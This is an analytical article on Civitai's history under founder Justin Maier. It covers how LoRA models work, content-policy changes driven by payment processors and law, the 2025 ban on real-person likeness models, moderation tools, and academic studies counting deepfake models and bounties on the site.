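# Civitai under Justin Maier: leadership and content policy

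## How Civitai works, who runs it and how its rules changed

Civitai is a website where people share, download and run AI models that generate images and, more recently, video, music and 3D objects. Justin Maier, a software developer in Boise, Idaho, founded it in 2022. That year, the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and modify. Large numbers of hobbyists modified it, and many posted the results on Civitai. The site had 100,000 registered users by January 2023 and 3 million by that November.

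Civitai's catalogue ranges from landscape styles and anime characters to pornography, and until May 2025 it also included models that reproduce the appearance of real people. These models drew the heaviest criticism because people can use them to make deepfakes, which are synthetic images or videos that show an identifiable real person. Some deepfakes are non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Civitai has rewritten its rules many times since 2023. The company, its critics and its users disagree about why it did so, how responsible a host is for what people do with files they download, and whether the 2025 ban on real-person models reduced abuse or only moved it elsewhere.

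### Checkpoints, LoRAs and Buzz

The basic item on Civitai is the checkpoint, a complete image-generation model. A user downloads it, opens it in free software on a computer with a strong graphics card, and types a description (the prompt) to generate a picture. Few hobbyists have the money and hardware to train a checkpoint from scratch, so most of them work on LoRAs (short for low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that each add one style, object, act or person to what a checkpoint can depict. Goldman reports in *I interviewed the founder of Civitai, an AI platform accused of deepfakes* that Maier sees the vast majority of the site's users as simply LoRA enthusiasts.

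Someone who likes loose watercolours might collect thirty scans, write a caption for each and put the same invented word, the trigger word, in every caption. Training software then works out a set of corrections, the LoRA, that pull the checkpoint's output towards the scans. Without the LoRA, the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk" might give a glossy, photograph-like lighthouse. With the LoRA switched on and the trigger word in the prompt, the lighthouse has bleeding pigment and bare paper showing through the sky. Everything about lighthouses still comes from the checkpoint, and the LoRA changes only the style. Civitai also lets people train LoRAs on its site, which took about an hour in 2023, according to *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* (2023).

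The arithmetic explains why these files are so small. A checkpoint consists largely of big tables of numbers. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. A LoRA leaves W alone and stores two thin tables, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), where r is a small number. When the user generates an image, the software replaces W with

W′ = W + s·BA

where s is a strength that the user sets. At s = 0 the checkpoint behaves as before. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers; with r = 8, the LoRA needs only 16,000 to correct it. And because the correction is a sum, a user can add several LoRAs by different people to one checkpoint. No single uploader then determines what the picture shows, which is a large part of why people argue over who is responsible for it.

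People without a suitable computer can use the generator on Civitai's site, choosing a checkpoint and LoRAs from the catalogue and typing a prompt. Civitai can inspect both the prompt and the picture in the generator, but it sees neither when someone runs a downloaded file on their own machine. The generator has steadily come to support more of the catalogue. In September 2026, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a repost of the company's own notes, Civitai began letting paying members load any checkpoint in the standard file format if the generator already supported its model family.

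Users pay for image generation in Buzz, the site's virtual currency, which they can buy or earn through activity on the site. They can also spend it on tips and rewards. Civitai set up a monthly pool for creators, funded by a portion of the previous month's revenue. It divides the pool among qualified creators according to how much Buzz each has "banked", so the makers of popular models can earn real money.

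A bounty is a public request for a model or image, with a Buzz reward for the entry the requester picks. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn* listed bounties among the ways the company profited from sexual images of real people. Researchers have since studied what users requested. In November 2026, Civitai also began letting customers hire a particular creator to make, for example, a LoRA. The site holds the Buzz until the customer accepts the work.

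### Maier, his staff and his investors

Maier described Civitai to Goldman as a "passion project" for the community around Stable Diffusion. Civitai began with four people and fewer than 100,000 users. By December 2023 it had a staff of 15 and, by the company's count, 10 million unique visitors a month. Best of AI's *Andreessen Horowitz backs Civitai, a generative AI content marketplace* (2023), which summarizes a TechCrunch report from the previous month, gives 12 to 13 million.

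According to the same summary, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $5.1 million funding round that valued Civitai at $20 million. That is a modest sum for a site with so many visitors and an expensive product. Civitai rented the computing power for its generator and relied on card companies to collect its income, so a handful of suppliers had, and used, a great deal of influence over the site.

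Maier has been the company's public face throughout. He was chief executive when he gave Goldman the 2023 interview, and in September 2026 his account still appeared on Hugging Face's *Civitai* page, the company's profile on another large model-sharing site. The page lists no job titles, so it suggests that he was still with the company but doesn't show what post he held. Staff who go by nicknames have often handled day-to-day communication with users. The best known of them, Faeia, was a community manager in December 2023 and told users when the generator's supplier objected to explicit images.

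### Filters and promises, 2023 and 2024

Before 2025, Civitai let users upload a model that reproduced an actor's likeness but banned sexual images of that actor. The rule's effectiveness depended on the company's ability to catch those images. On December 5, 2023, the news site 404 Media published an investigation into what people were making with Civitai's own generator. The site's reporters had seen prompts seeking nonconsensual sexual images of real people. They had also obtained internal messages from OctoML, which ran the generator on rented Amazon servers, in which executives said that some of the output "could be categorized as child pornography".

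Civitai introduced two filters the same day, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. One refused prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. When reporters tested it two days later, it blocked some names but not others. The second filter was an embedding, a small file that steers a model's output. Civitai applied it automatically when it detected a mature theme in a prompt, to make the model less likely to depict children. By the evening of the launch, Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images.

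OctoML was not satisfied and put its own filter on everything it generated for Civitai. For a few days, the contractor's filter, which blocked even ordinary nudity, determined what people could make on the site. OctoML then ended the business relationship, citing its commitment to "the safe and responsible use of AI". Faeia advised users to contact OctoML if they thought it had blocked their pictures unfairly. Civitai said it wanted a provider that believed in "the open source way", and by that Saturday it was telling users that it had found a candidate and that explicit generation could return the next day.

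In April 2024 Civitai signed a set of child-safety commitments organised by two non-profits, Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human. OpenAI, Google, Meta and other large developers signed the same commitments. Civitai promised to minimise its hosting of third-party models that produce sexual images of children, to remove models and services built to produce them, to detect and report such images, and to publish its progress every three months.

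*Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) reviews Civitai's answers to a Thorn survey covering November 2024 to January 2025. Of nine commitments, two did not apply because Civitai trains no models of its own. Portnoff saw no remaining gap in two others and some progress in three. Civitai had not started on the last two, which were to mark generated images so that others can trace their origin and to encourage developers to build in child safety, for instance by publishing safety information with their models. Thorn did not audit the answers, so the tally reflects what Civitai chose to report. The commitments dealt only with children, and likeness models of adults stayed on the site under the old rule.

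### The changes of 2025

Pressure from payment companies led to most of the changes that followed. Payment processors handle card payments for websites and can refuse a site as a customer. They must also follow the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. In January 2025, processors told Civitai to remove all explicit content or lose the ability to take payments, according to a statement it made to users nine months later (Civitai, 2025). Civitai did not remove all explicit content, but in April it restricted what it allowed.

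404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned depictions of incest and self-harm, along with fetishes involving urine, vomit, menstruation or diapers. It also banned images of firearms pointed at people and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Content depicting real people could stay, but the company made it harder to find and stopped its makers from earning money on it. Uploaders now had to supply metadata showing the prompt, model and settings used to make an image. Anyone who fed an existing picture into the generator had to accept at least 50% alteration, which kept people from submitting a photograph and getting nearly the same one back.

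Civitai publicly attributed these changes to growing scrutiny from "regulators, legislators, and the general public". Its November 2025 post about moderation, *From Regex to Real-Time*, gave a narrower explanation, saying the company had needed several new content categories in April "to meet the needs of payment processors". The list itself fits the later explanation better, since it includes diapers and hypnosis, which legislators were hardly debating that spring.

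Civitai lost card payments despite its concessions. On May 20, the company warned in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its processor would stop service that Friday. The processor stopped a day early, on May 22. After that, nobody could buy Buzz or start a membership by card, as 404 Media had reported in advance in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Some users asked why Civitai did not undo the April rules, since they had failed. The company replied that specialist processors that accept riskier customers would not open talks without those rules.

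Also on May 22, Civitai banned all depictions of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) applies the ban to every model and image based on a real person, whether a celebrity, an influencer or a private individual, and regardless of rating. The ban covered fully clothed portraits, as well as fan art of a film character if it showed the actor's face. The company gave the example of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Uploaders could still access their files for a short time before Civitai removed them.

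Civitai said the removal was required to continue its talks with specialist payment partners, and that it had to finish the work that week. It also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed days earlier, and the European Union's AI Act. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* likewise reported both payment pressure and legislation. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. It does not cover an innocuous picture of Indiana Jones. New law may well have made Civitai and its prospective partners nervous, but the breadth of the ban and the one-week deadline suggest that the payment talks mattered more.

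Civitai faced two more outside restrictions that summer. Stability AI changed its acceptable use policy, effective July 31, to forbid sexually explicit output from its models. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the company removed Stability's newer models from its generator and deleted fewer than 6,000 images rated R or above that people had made with those models or their derivatives. The change did not affect the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, or models derived from SDXL. Civitai also removed another 563 LoRAs and other derivatives from the generator but kept hosting them for download.

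British users lost all access that July, when the age-check duties of the UK's Online Safety Act came into force. If they followed a link to a model, they saw a notice that their region was blocked.

Card payments returned in October 2025. Civitai had opened Civitai Green in August as a filtered view of the main site without explicit content. On October 13 it relaunched Green as a separate platform that took card payments through Stripe, a large mainstream processor. Buzz now came in three colours. Customers bought Green Buzz by card and spent it on Civitai Green. Yellow Buzz belonged to the main site and was the only kind users could spend on explicit images. Blue Buzz, which users earn for free, worked on both sites, but from that day they could spend it only on images without explicit content.

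Civitai said that the payment companies required the restriction on Blue Buzz and that free credit had helped bad actors test harmful prompts against its safety systems. The type of Buzz users could spend on generating an image now depended on the image's content, but they could still spend Blue Buzz on training LoRAs because the company classed training as "SFW infrastructure work" (SFW means safe for work).

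### Two sites from April 2026

In the October announcement, Civitai called civitai.com its "freedom-first platform" and promised that this would not change. However, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, civitai.com became the safe-for-work site about six months later, in April 2026, and all mature content moved to a new address, civitai.red, largely because of pressure from mainstream payment processors. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* adds that civitai.red has the full catalogue and accepts only cryptocurrency. Sogni sells a rival service and has an interest in making the move sound inconvenient, but Civitai's own release notes from later that year match the general picture. According to those notes, civitai.com refuses to generate mature images and pays prizes in Green Buzz, while winners on civitai.red can choose Green or Yellow.

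Since early November 2026, creators have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover picture on civitai.com and civitai.red. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content. Releasebot quotes the company's explanation that "It stays one model", with both listings sharing the same files, downloads, reviews and statistics. A checkpoint can therefore have a landscape as its cover on civitai.com and an explicit image on civitai.red, but visitors to either site will download the same files.

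The two sites also have separate terms of service, which Civitai has loosened as well as tightened. In late September 2026 it relaxed parts of the civitai.red terms. It dropped the rule against sexual content in a mind-altered state, which had developed from the April 2025 ban on hypnosis, but kept its prohibitions on drugs in sexual content and on non-consent. It limited a ban on flatulence to sexual content and specified that the incest rule covers human and humanoid characters. If Sogni is right that civitai.red doesn't accept cards, Civitai loosened one of its 2025 restrictions on the site where card companies had the least influence over it, as one would expect if payment companies had been the reason for the restriction. The notes do not give the company's motive.

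On October 9, Civitai revised the terms of both sites. They now explicitly prohibit violence against minors, including violent settings where an image shows or implies harm to a minor, with an exception for ordinary play and small accidents. On civitai.com, this replaced a vague line about "dangerous, harmful or inappropriate situations". A second new item there forbids sexual content involving minors in any style, including drawings. Users of both sites had to accept the terms again.

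Civitai also changed how it enforced its rules during these months. In August it began telling people which rule they had broken when it removed their work. Earlier notices had mentioned only a violation of the terms. In October it opened an appeals form on the site and began refusing copies of models that another creator had already published. That month it also stopped checking the captions users write for their training images and checked only the trigger word.

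Neither revision of the terms changed the ban on likenesses of real people. When Civitai announced that ban in May 2025, it said it was working with industry partners on ways to verify consent, which might eventually allow likeness models to return for people who had agreed to them.

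## The company's case: open sharing, moderation and payment pressure

Maier had raised a similar idea in December 2023, when he said that Civitai was working on a way for people to "claim their likeness", according to VentureBeat's *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*. After 404 Media's reports on deepfakes, a public relations firm acting for Civitai had offered the interview as an exclusive to Goldman, then a senior writer at VentureBeat. Maier does not seem to have given another interview on that scale, so it is still the best guide to why he thinks Civitai should exist and why he allowed content he disliked.

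### Maier's defence of open models

Maier came to image generation as a hobbyist. In August 2022 a friend showed him Midjourney, a commercial image generator, which he found limited in speed and style. Users of Stable Diffusion were training models on particular styles and on their own faces, and Maier made a model of each member of his family. People were posting these models on Reddit and Discord, and he wanted an easier way to browse them. Civitai opened that November with 50 models, which he said was about all the community had made in three months. A year later users were adding 500 a day.

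Goldman asked why he had not banned explicit content, as Midjourney and OpenAI had. Maier replied that he had grown up Mormon and was no great fan of pornography, but that a ban might have stunted the community too early. He cited the parable of the weeds from the Gospel of Matthew, in which servants must leave the weeds until harvest because pulling them up would uproot the wheat as well. Here the wheat is technical progress. People who wanted better pornography trained checkpoints on bodies, and those checkpoints also produced better hands and faces. Other hobbyists then merged them with their own checkpoints, in the simplest case by averaging the numbers in the two, so a model for anime or fashion could improve in the same way.

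As evidence, Maier cited Stability AI, which had retrained Stable Diffusion on heavily filtered pictures after complaints about nudity. He said the resulting model could not render good-looking people. The example is real but weaker than he made it sound. When Stability AI released a corrected version in December 2022, it said its filter had removed a great many pictures of people. The new filter still excluded adult images but wrongly removed fewer others, and the new model rendered people better. Careful filtering might therefore have kept most of the useful pictures.

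The anatomy argument also doesn't justify likeness models. A checkpoint trained on thousands of nudes may well learn something general about bodies, but a LoRA trained on thirty photographs of one actress adds only her appearance. Banning it would restrict fan artists and satirists somewhat, but it wouldn't make image models any worse at drawing fingers. To defend these models, Maier had to rely on his other claim, that few people misused them.

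He told Goldman that bad actors were "such a small portion" of the site's use but were making Civitai "an easy target". He complained that 404 Media had relied on figures from June 2023, when the company was still testing its generator internally, and said that half the staff worked on moderation. Civitai had a staff of 15, so seven or eight people were moderating while users generated 3 million images a day. At that volume, even a small share of abuse could have meant many victims. If one image in a thousand had been abusive, the site would have produced 3,000 abusive images a day.

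Maier also said that Civitai's policies predated the reporting. That may be true of the written rules, which included three strikes for most offences and an immediate ban for sexual images of children. But Civitai added the celebrity filter on the day 404 Media published its investigation of the generator, amid what the outlet described as a rapid series of changes.

He took some comfort in how rarely people asked Civitai to remove anything. Artists had done so five or six times. The company had taken down a bounty for an Instagram influencer's likeness after seeing her concern in the press, although she never contacted it. She had told reporters that she did not know what she could do. Only the person who posted a bounty could see the entries, so others in her position might never have learned that anyone had made a model of them, which makes the number of complaints a poor measure of harm.

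A company representative conceded that Civitai cannot control a model after someone downloads it. A person could use a Tom Cruise model from the site in other software to make explicit images. The representative insisted that nobody could create or post such content on Civitai itself. Reporters who tested the celebrity filter that month had found names it missed.

### How card companies can set content rules

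In 2023 Maier told VentureBeat that he had just met Spencer Cox, the governor of Utah, to discuss how to regulate AI with a light touch. But the pressure that reshaped the site came through the card payment system.

Suppose a user buys $10 of Buzz with a Visa card. Civitai's website passes the card details to its payment processor, which sends a request through the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on Civitai's behalf. Visa's network carries the request to the bank that issued the card. If that bank approves, the money returns by the same route, and the companies along it keep small fees. Civitai deals with the processor, and perhaps the acquiring bank, but normally has no contract with Visa.

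Losses follow the same route. When a buyer successfully disputes a charge, the issuing bank refunds the buyer and recovers the money from the acquiring bank, which recovers it from Civitai if Civitai can still pay. Visa or Mastercard can also fine an acquiring bank when one of its customers breaks the network's rules, and the bank usually passes the fine down under its contracts. On a $10 sale, a processor earns well under a dollar and takes on a share of a much larger risk. Dropping a small, controversial customer is often cheaper, and the processor does not have to show that the customer broke any law.

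Since October 2021 Mastercard has required banks to ensure that adult sites check the age and identity of everyone who appears in or uploads explicit material, review it before publication and resolve complaints within seven business days. A studio that films consenting adults can meet these requirements, but someone who uploads a LoRA of an actress has no consent form from her, and an invented person has no identity to check.

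Neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to have said anything publicly about Civitai. Civitai did not name the processor that dropped it, so outsiders cannot tell which rule, if any, the processor was applying.

The card networks also have legal worries. In July 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Visa must face claims that it knew about and profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub, as Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn* reported. The judge dismissed the claims against hedge funds that had lent money to Pornhub's parent company. *Court: Visa Must Face Claims of Monetizing CSAM* (McGrady, 2026) reports that the allegations against Visa also cover other websites under the same ownership. The ruling does not establish that Visa did anything wrong. It came more than a year after Civitai lost card payments, but the lawsuit dates from 2021, so payment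 companies already had reason to worry about liability for what their customers host.

Payment processors have not applied their rules evenly. Stripe refuses adult businesses, yet 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported in 2023 that Stripe was processing payments for sites that people used to make sexual images of others without consent, and discussed Civitai as an example. Small companies can do little when a processor decides to act. Itch.io, a marketplace for independent games, came under similar pressure over explicit content. PC Gamer's *Itch.io is 'actively reaching out to other payment processors'* reported that it had "limited ability to push back" compared with Valve, which runs the far larger game store Steam.

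### Did payment companies force the changes?

Civitai gave its bluntest explanation in a post in October 2025, saying that payment processors had told it in January to remove all explicit content and were not interested in better moderation or a smaller amount of such content. The post uses "I", but copies of it show no author, so it cannot safely be attributed to Maier. In April, the company had blamed growing scrutiny and said only that some things had to change "in order to continue operating", as quoted in 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*.

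In October, Civitai had a motive to blame the processors because it was announcing an unpopular restriction on free Buzz. It quoted no letter or email recording the January demand. But a competitor's experience supports its account. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornography and models of celebrities and cited pressure from processors.

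Civitai was dealing with two kinds of payment processor. Its existing processor wanted no explicit content, so banning incest and diapers in April could hardly have satisfied it. The specialist processors that required the April rules would at least talk to a site that allowed some explicit content. The rules did not save the existing arrangement, and in May Civitai told users that the processors still found the site "outside their comfort zone".

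Maier kept explicit content, but the company gave up likeness models in the same week that it announced the cutoff of card payments. LA Weekly was therefore only partly right to describe him as looking for another way to take cards instead of ending the disputed content.

Civitai cited legislation as well as payments as reasons for that ban. In its announcement, which 404 Media quoted, the company said that it had often defended the value of likeness content and had not made the decision lightly. Neither of the two laws it named required such a broad ban. The Take It Down Act bans publishing intimate images without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers published images, not the LoRAs that people can use to make them.

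As it stood in May 2025, the EU's AI Act would require people who published deepfakes to disclose that the images were artificial, with a lighter duty for work that was clearly art or satire. The requirement was not due to apply until August 2026. Under either law, Civitai could have kept a clothed portrait of an actor and the model that produced it.

Even if the payment talks set the deadline, a cautious lawyer might still have recommended the ban as a simpler way to comply with the laws. Some people were bound to combine likeness models with explicit ones, and a company with few staff would find it easier to delete the whole category than to judge each image within 48 hours of a complaint.

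Civitai responded differently to Britain's Online Safety Act, blocking the country and leaving its catalogue unchanged. Its notice to British visitors, reproduced on the Privacy Guides forum in *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, complained of biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff. Civitai concluded that it could not feasibly comply. It could have blocked the EU too if the AI Act had been the main problem, but it could hardly have blocked the United States.

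Payment pressure and concern about abuse can both be part of the explanation, though, because Maier's trouble with card companies stemmed partly from deepfakes. By 2025 Civitai had attracted almost two years of press coverage about them, which would have made any processor wary of the company.

### The cost of losing cards

In May 2025 Civitai assured users that it had "months of runway" and expected card payments back the next month. Card payments took nearly five months to return, and then only on the site without explicit content. Before losing them, Civitai sold annual memberships and bulk packs of Buzz. It then turned to cryptocurrency and gift cards, and planned direct bank transfers for American customers. It also tried ZKP2P, which lets a buyer pay a stranger through an ordinary payment app and receive cryptocurrency once a cryptographic proof confirms the transfer.

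The alternatives to card payments were poor substitutes. The number of people buying Buzz in a month fell about 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Civitai didn't publish revenue figures with these, so the loss in money could have been larger or smaller. Part of the fall probably came from Civitai banning likeness models and blocking British users during those months, and from customers having stocked up in May. Still, the loss of card payments is the most likely main cause, because most people have a bank card and few keep cryptocurrency.

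Cryptocurrency also remained awkward to use. In September 2026, Civitai fixed a deposit screen that sometimes did not show the minimum amount, according to Releasebot. Anyone who sent less than the minimum could not get the money back.

### How Civitai checks images

While it looked for a processor, Civitai was also rebuilding its moderation, as it described in its November 2025 post. At the start of 2025 it relied mainly on regular expressions, rules that match patterns of characters. A rule might match a celebrity's name near a sexual term, allowing for misspellings. Civitai's rules covered 18,000 concepts and their variations. It also sent prompts to OpenAI's moderation service, and on some checkpoints it used LoRAs to stop certain kinds of content from appearing together.

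Users get around text rules by finding new spellings, and each patch an engineer writes takes several days to reach the site. The rules can also block innocent words. In October 2026 Civitai fixed a fault that had stopped users from giving a competition a name like "Fukushima", presumably because of the word's first few letters.

In March 2025 the company added a vision-language model, an AI system that classifies pictures or describes them in words. Staff write a policy defining, for example, a firearm pointed at a person, and the system checks generated images against it. Staff use tools from the company Moonbounce to test a policy change on hundreds of sample images before applying it to the site. Civitai estimates that this cut the time needed to add the processors' new categories in April from weeks to hours.

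When someone uses the generator, software now scans the prompt and then classifies the finished picture. A separate detector looks for celebrities and other real people, and tools from Thorn look for child sexual abuse material. Civitai also checks pictures that users upload and scans comments, usernames and model descriptions.

Users help decide how explicit an image is. Since May 2025 they have voted through a game, *Knights of New Order*, which by the company's count collects millions of ratings a month. In the version released in November 2026, a player at the Knight rank earns 100 gold for each correct vote, and 400 gold is worth one Buzz. This low pay may encourage people to vote quickly. Creators can raise the rating of their own images immediately, but a request to lower one goes to review.

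In 2026 Civitai also posted an age classifier for anime images and a text-safety model to its Hugging Face account. It did not say whether it uses either in moderation. The age classifier would be useful for enforcing civitai.com's newer rule against sexual drawings of minors, since drawn characters have no real age to verify.

Civitai agreed to report on its child-safety commitments every three months, while the much larger OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to do so once a year, according to Portnoff.

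The November post contains no error rates, which matter a great deal on a site this size. If one in 10,000 of the 3 million images a day from 2023 broke a rule, a system that caught 99% of those 300 images would miss three. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the acceptable images, it would block about 30,000 a day. These rates are invented, and Civitai's real ones could be far better or worse. The company also did not publish how many likeness models it had caught since the ban, or how often the players' ratings were right.

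Civitai argued that correcting mistakes quickly matters more than being accurate at the start. That is reasonable when a payment processor adds a fetish to its list of banned content, but less reassuring for someone whose face appears in an explicit image, because others may copy the image before Civitai corrects the mistake.

The company credited its moderation with bringing Stripe back in October 2025. Stripe returned only for Civitai Green, which excludes explicit content, so a simpler explanation is that Civitai now offered a site Stripe could accept. Good moderation would still have helped, since Civitai had to keep explicit images off Green while users kept making them elsewhere on Civitai.

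### The "freedom-first" promise and deCivitai

In the October 2025 announcement, Civitai also presented Green as a first step towards "deCivitai", a system in which thousands of communities would run their own versions of the site, each with its own rules, and connect through open protocols so that no payment processor or government could shut down the whole network. The writer called asking for permission "a losing game" and invited users who wanted to run a community to fill in a survey.

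In the same post, the company had promised that civitai.com would remain "freedom-first". The split of April 2026 broke that promise. The company did keep a place for explicit content, which payment processors had wanted removed entirely, but its promise was about civitai.com. Users who wanted the old catalogue had to go to civitai.red and, if Sogni is right, pay in cryptocurrency.

DeCivitai does not appear in the company's release notes from August to November 2026. The closest feature in them is Hubs, which lets users build and share an image feed from creators and models they like. A Hub has its own limit on explicit content, but it is a feed within Civitai, and its owner cannot write separate terms of service.

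The plan also conflicted with the company's argument about moderation. In November 2025 Civitai said its compliance partners could see how much control it had over its content. A month earlier it had proposed a network it would not control, where any community could choose to run without a celebrity detector.

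## The safety critics' case and the studies behind it

Civitai's critics doubted that a site's celebrity detector could achieve much, because it could not check what people made elsewhere with downloaded models. Until May 2025, Civitai hosted tens of thousands of models of real people and many models for sexual acts and body parts. The critics argued that banning sexual images of real people did little while users could download both kinds of model and combine them.

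404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* (2023) set out this case early. Its reporters saw sexual images of real people, made with the site's models, on other platforms, on Civitai's Discord server and on Civitai itself, where the rules already forbade them. They also interviewed sex workers whose pictures were used without their consent to train sexual models, and who were terrified of what this would do to their lives. A ban on likeness models does not protect these workers, because a model of a sexual act can be trained on footage of many performers without reproducing anyone's face.

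Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told the reporters that the basic problem was as old as deepfakes but that the tools had become easier to use. He said that people with a modest online presence were now at risk as well as the very famous, and that the money in the trade gave others a reason to make more deepfakes. Academics later tried to measure the size of that trade on Civitai.

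### How many likeness models were there?

For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected the public records of every Civitai model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, downloaded 14.9 million times in total since November 2022. Both figures cover Civitai alone, though newspapers often quote them for the whole internet. The models averaged about 430 downloads each, and the hundred most popular accounted for less than a tenth of the total, so demand extended well beyond a few stars.

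The finding that 96% of the models depict women comes from a separate, smaller sample. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" (a newer open image generator, released in August 2024) in their names. They discarded rarely used models and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 reproduced an identifiable person, and roughly nine in ten of those were on Civitai. The 96% applies only to this sample, but the full catalogue was probably similar, since 97 of the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

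Some of the "celebrities" were hardly famous. More than 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Half of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded a "Celebrity" model had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Tips for all these models came to about $1,500 worth of Buzz, which suggests that tips were not the main reason people made them.

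The models' purpose is harder to establish. About 14.5% carried the tag "sexy", but only 77 models carried "nude" and 46 "nsfw". Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave creators good reason to avoid the blunter tags, so the low numbers don't show that few models were meant for making such images. The "sexy" tag doesn't prove that a model was meant for that either. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not test what the models produced. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) disclosed in the university's press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, that Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the research. Google makes competing image generators, but it did not fund the study, and anyone could have checked the counts against Civitai's public records at the time.

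Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached almost the same number using a different method. They collected records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models that users had published by the end of 2024 or shortly after. The models included 221,304 add-ons, such as LoRAs. Civitai's own database flagged 33,804 of these add-ons (15.27%) as "person of interest", its label for models of real people. The 2026 version in *Big Data & Society* gives the same rounded totals for images and models.

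The two counts use different labels and differ by only 2%, which makes them fairly solid evidence. In mid-2025, 404 Media's *a16z-Backed AI Site Civitai Is Mostly Porn, Despite Claiming Otherwise* put the number above 50,000. Creators added almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024 alone, and five more months at that pace would account for most of the difference between the earlier counts and 404 Media's figure.

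Wagner and Cetinic also tried to identify the people the models depicted. They gave the names to three language models and kept a person only if at least two agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group for both sexes, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. Language models recognise only people with a public record, so this step would have excluded private individuals, such as a former classmate or colleague. The studies therefore do not estimate how many private individuals had a model made of them.

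Wagner and Cetinic also found a problem with how hobbyists train LoRAs. Many let software write the captions for their training pictures, and the most popular captioning tools take their vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexual terms. The researchers examined the 40,000 most downloaded files on Civitai. Among those with readable captions, about half contained at least one sexual term, and 5.6% contained words that usually refer to sexualised drawings of children. Captions don't show what users later made with a file, and automatic captions contain errors. But sexual vocabulary entered many models whether or not their makers had thought about it.

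### Bounties and the people they named

Civitai's bounties showed researchers what people wanted and would pay for. When the feature appeared in late 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one request for a model of a private person with no significant presence online. Another request, which Civitai later removed, named the Instagram influencer Michele Alves. Alves said that people had misused her image for years and that she was "very afraid of what this can become".

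Maier told VentureBeat that users had already been commissioning models from each other on Discord and Patreon for tips, and that bounties gave newcomers a chance to build a reputation. A company representative added that anyone publishing a model from a bounty had to supply at least three sample images. Software scanned the images, and a human moderator reviewed any that combined a real-person model with suggestive content. These checks governed what appeared in the public catalogue, and someone who wanted a model only for private use did not need to publish it.

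Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, analysed 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They classed 43% as explicit because Civitai had rated at least one of the example images R or higher. Adding requests that were explicit only in their wording raised the share to 48%. Explicit requests made up more than half of the weekly total by September 2024, and their share kept rising. They accounted for 69% of video requests over the whole period.

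Requests for deepfakes were much rarer. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sort the bounties by theme, and a person then checked each one marked as depicting someone real, confirming 323, or 6.7% of the total. Of these, 289 sought images or models of women and 31 of men. Only 24 were openly explicit. The count of 24 may be low, because GPT-4.1 refuses very explicit pictures and so classified the bounties Civitai had rated explicit from their titles and descriptions alone. It could have missed a request that identified someone only by photograph. A clothed example image also doesn't show what the buyer meant to do with a finished LoRA.

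In four cases the requester claimed to be the person or the person's spouse. One said so only after other users questioned the request. Civitai gave nobody a way to check these claims.

The requests were somewhat concentrated. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the deepfake bounties, compared with 53% of the non-explicit bounties and 49% of the explicit ones. Ghosh and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.45 for deepfakes, 0.41 for non-explicit requests and 0.37 for explicit ones, on a scale where 0 means everyone posts equally often and values near 1 mean one person posts almost everything. These differences are small and provide little evidence that Civitai could have solved the problem by banning a few very active customers.

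Civitai applied its own rules unevenly. It displayed a notice on some bounties for real people, saying that only work-safe images were acceptable and telling the person depicted how to request removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-explicit deepfake bounties but on only 58% of the explicit ones, where it mattered most. There were few explicit bounties, and ten of them lacked the notice. In August 2024, Civitai prohibited all bounties for real people, nine months before it banned depictions of real people across the site. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued after the bounty ban.

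Explicit bounties paid $6.00 on average and about $13,800 in total over the period, and the others paid nearly as much. Some requesters paid extra people unofficially, so the true totals were higher, but bounties can't have been a large business for a company with millions of visitors. They matter more as evidence that Civitai had built a feature that let strangers order a model of a particular woman.

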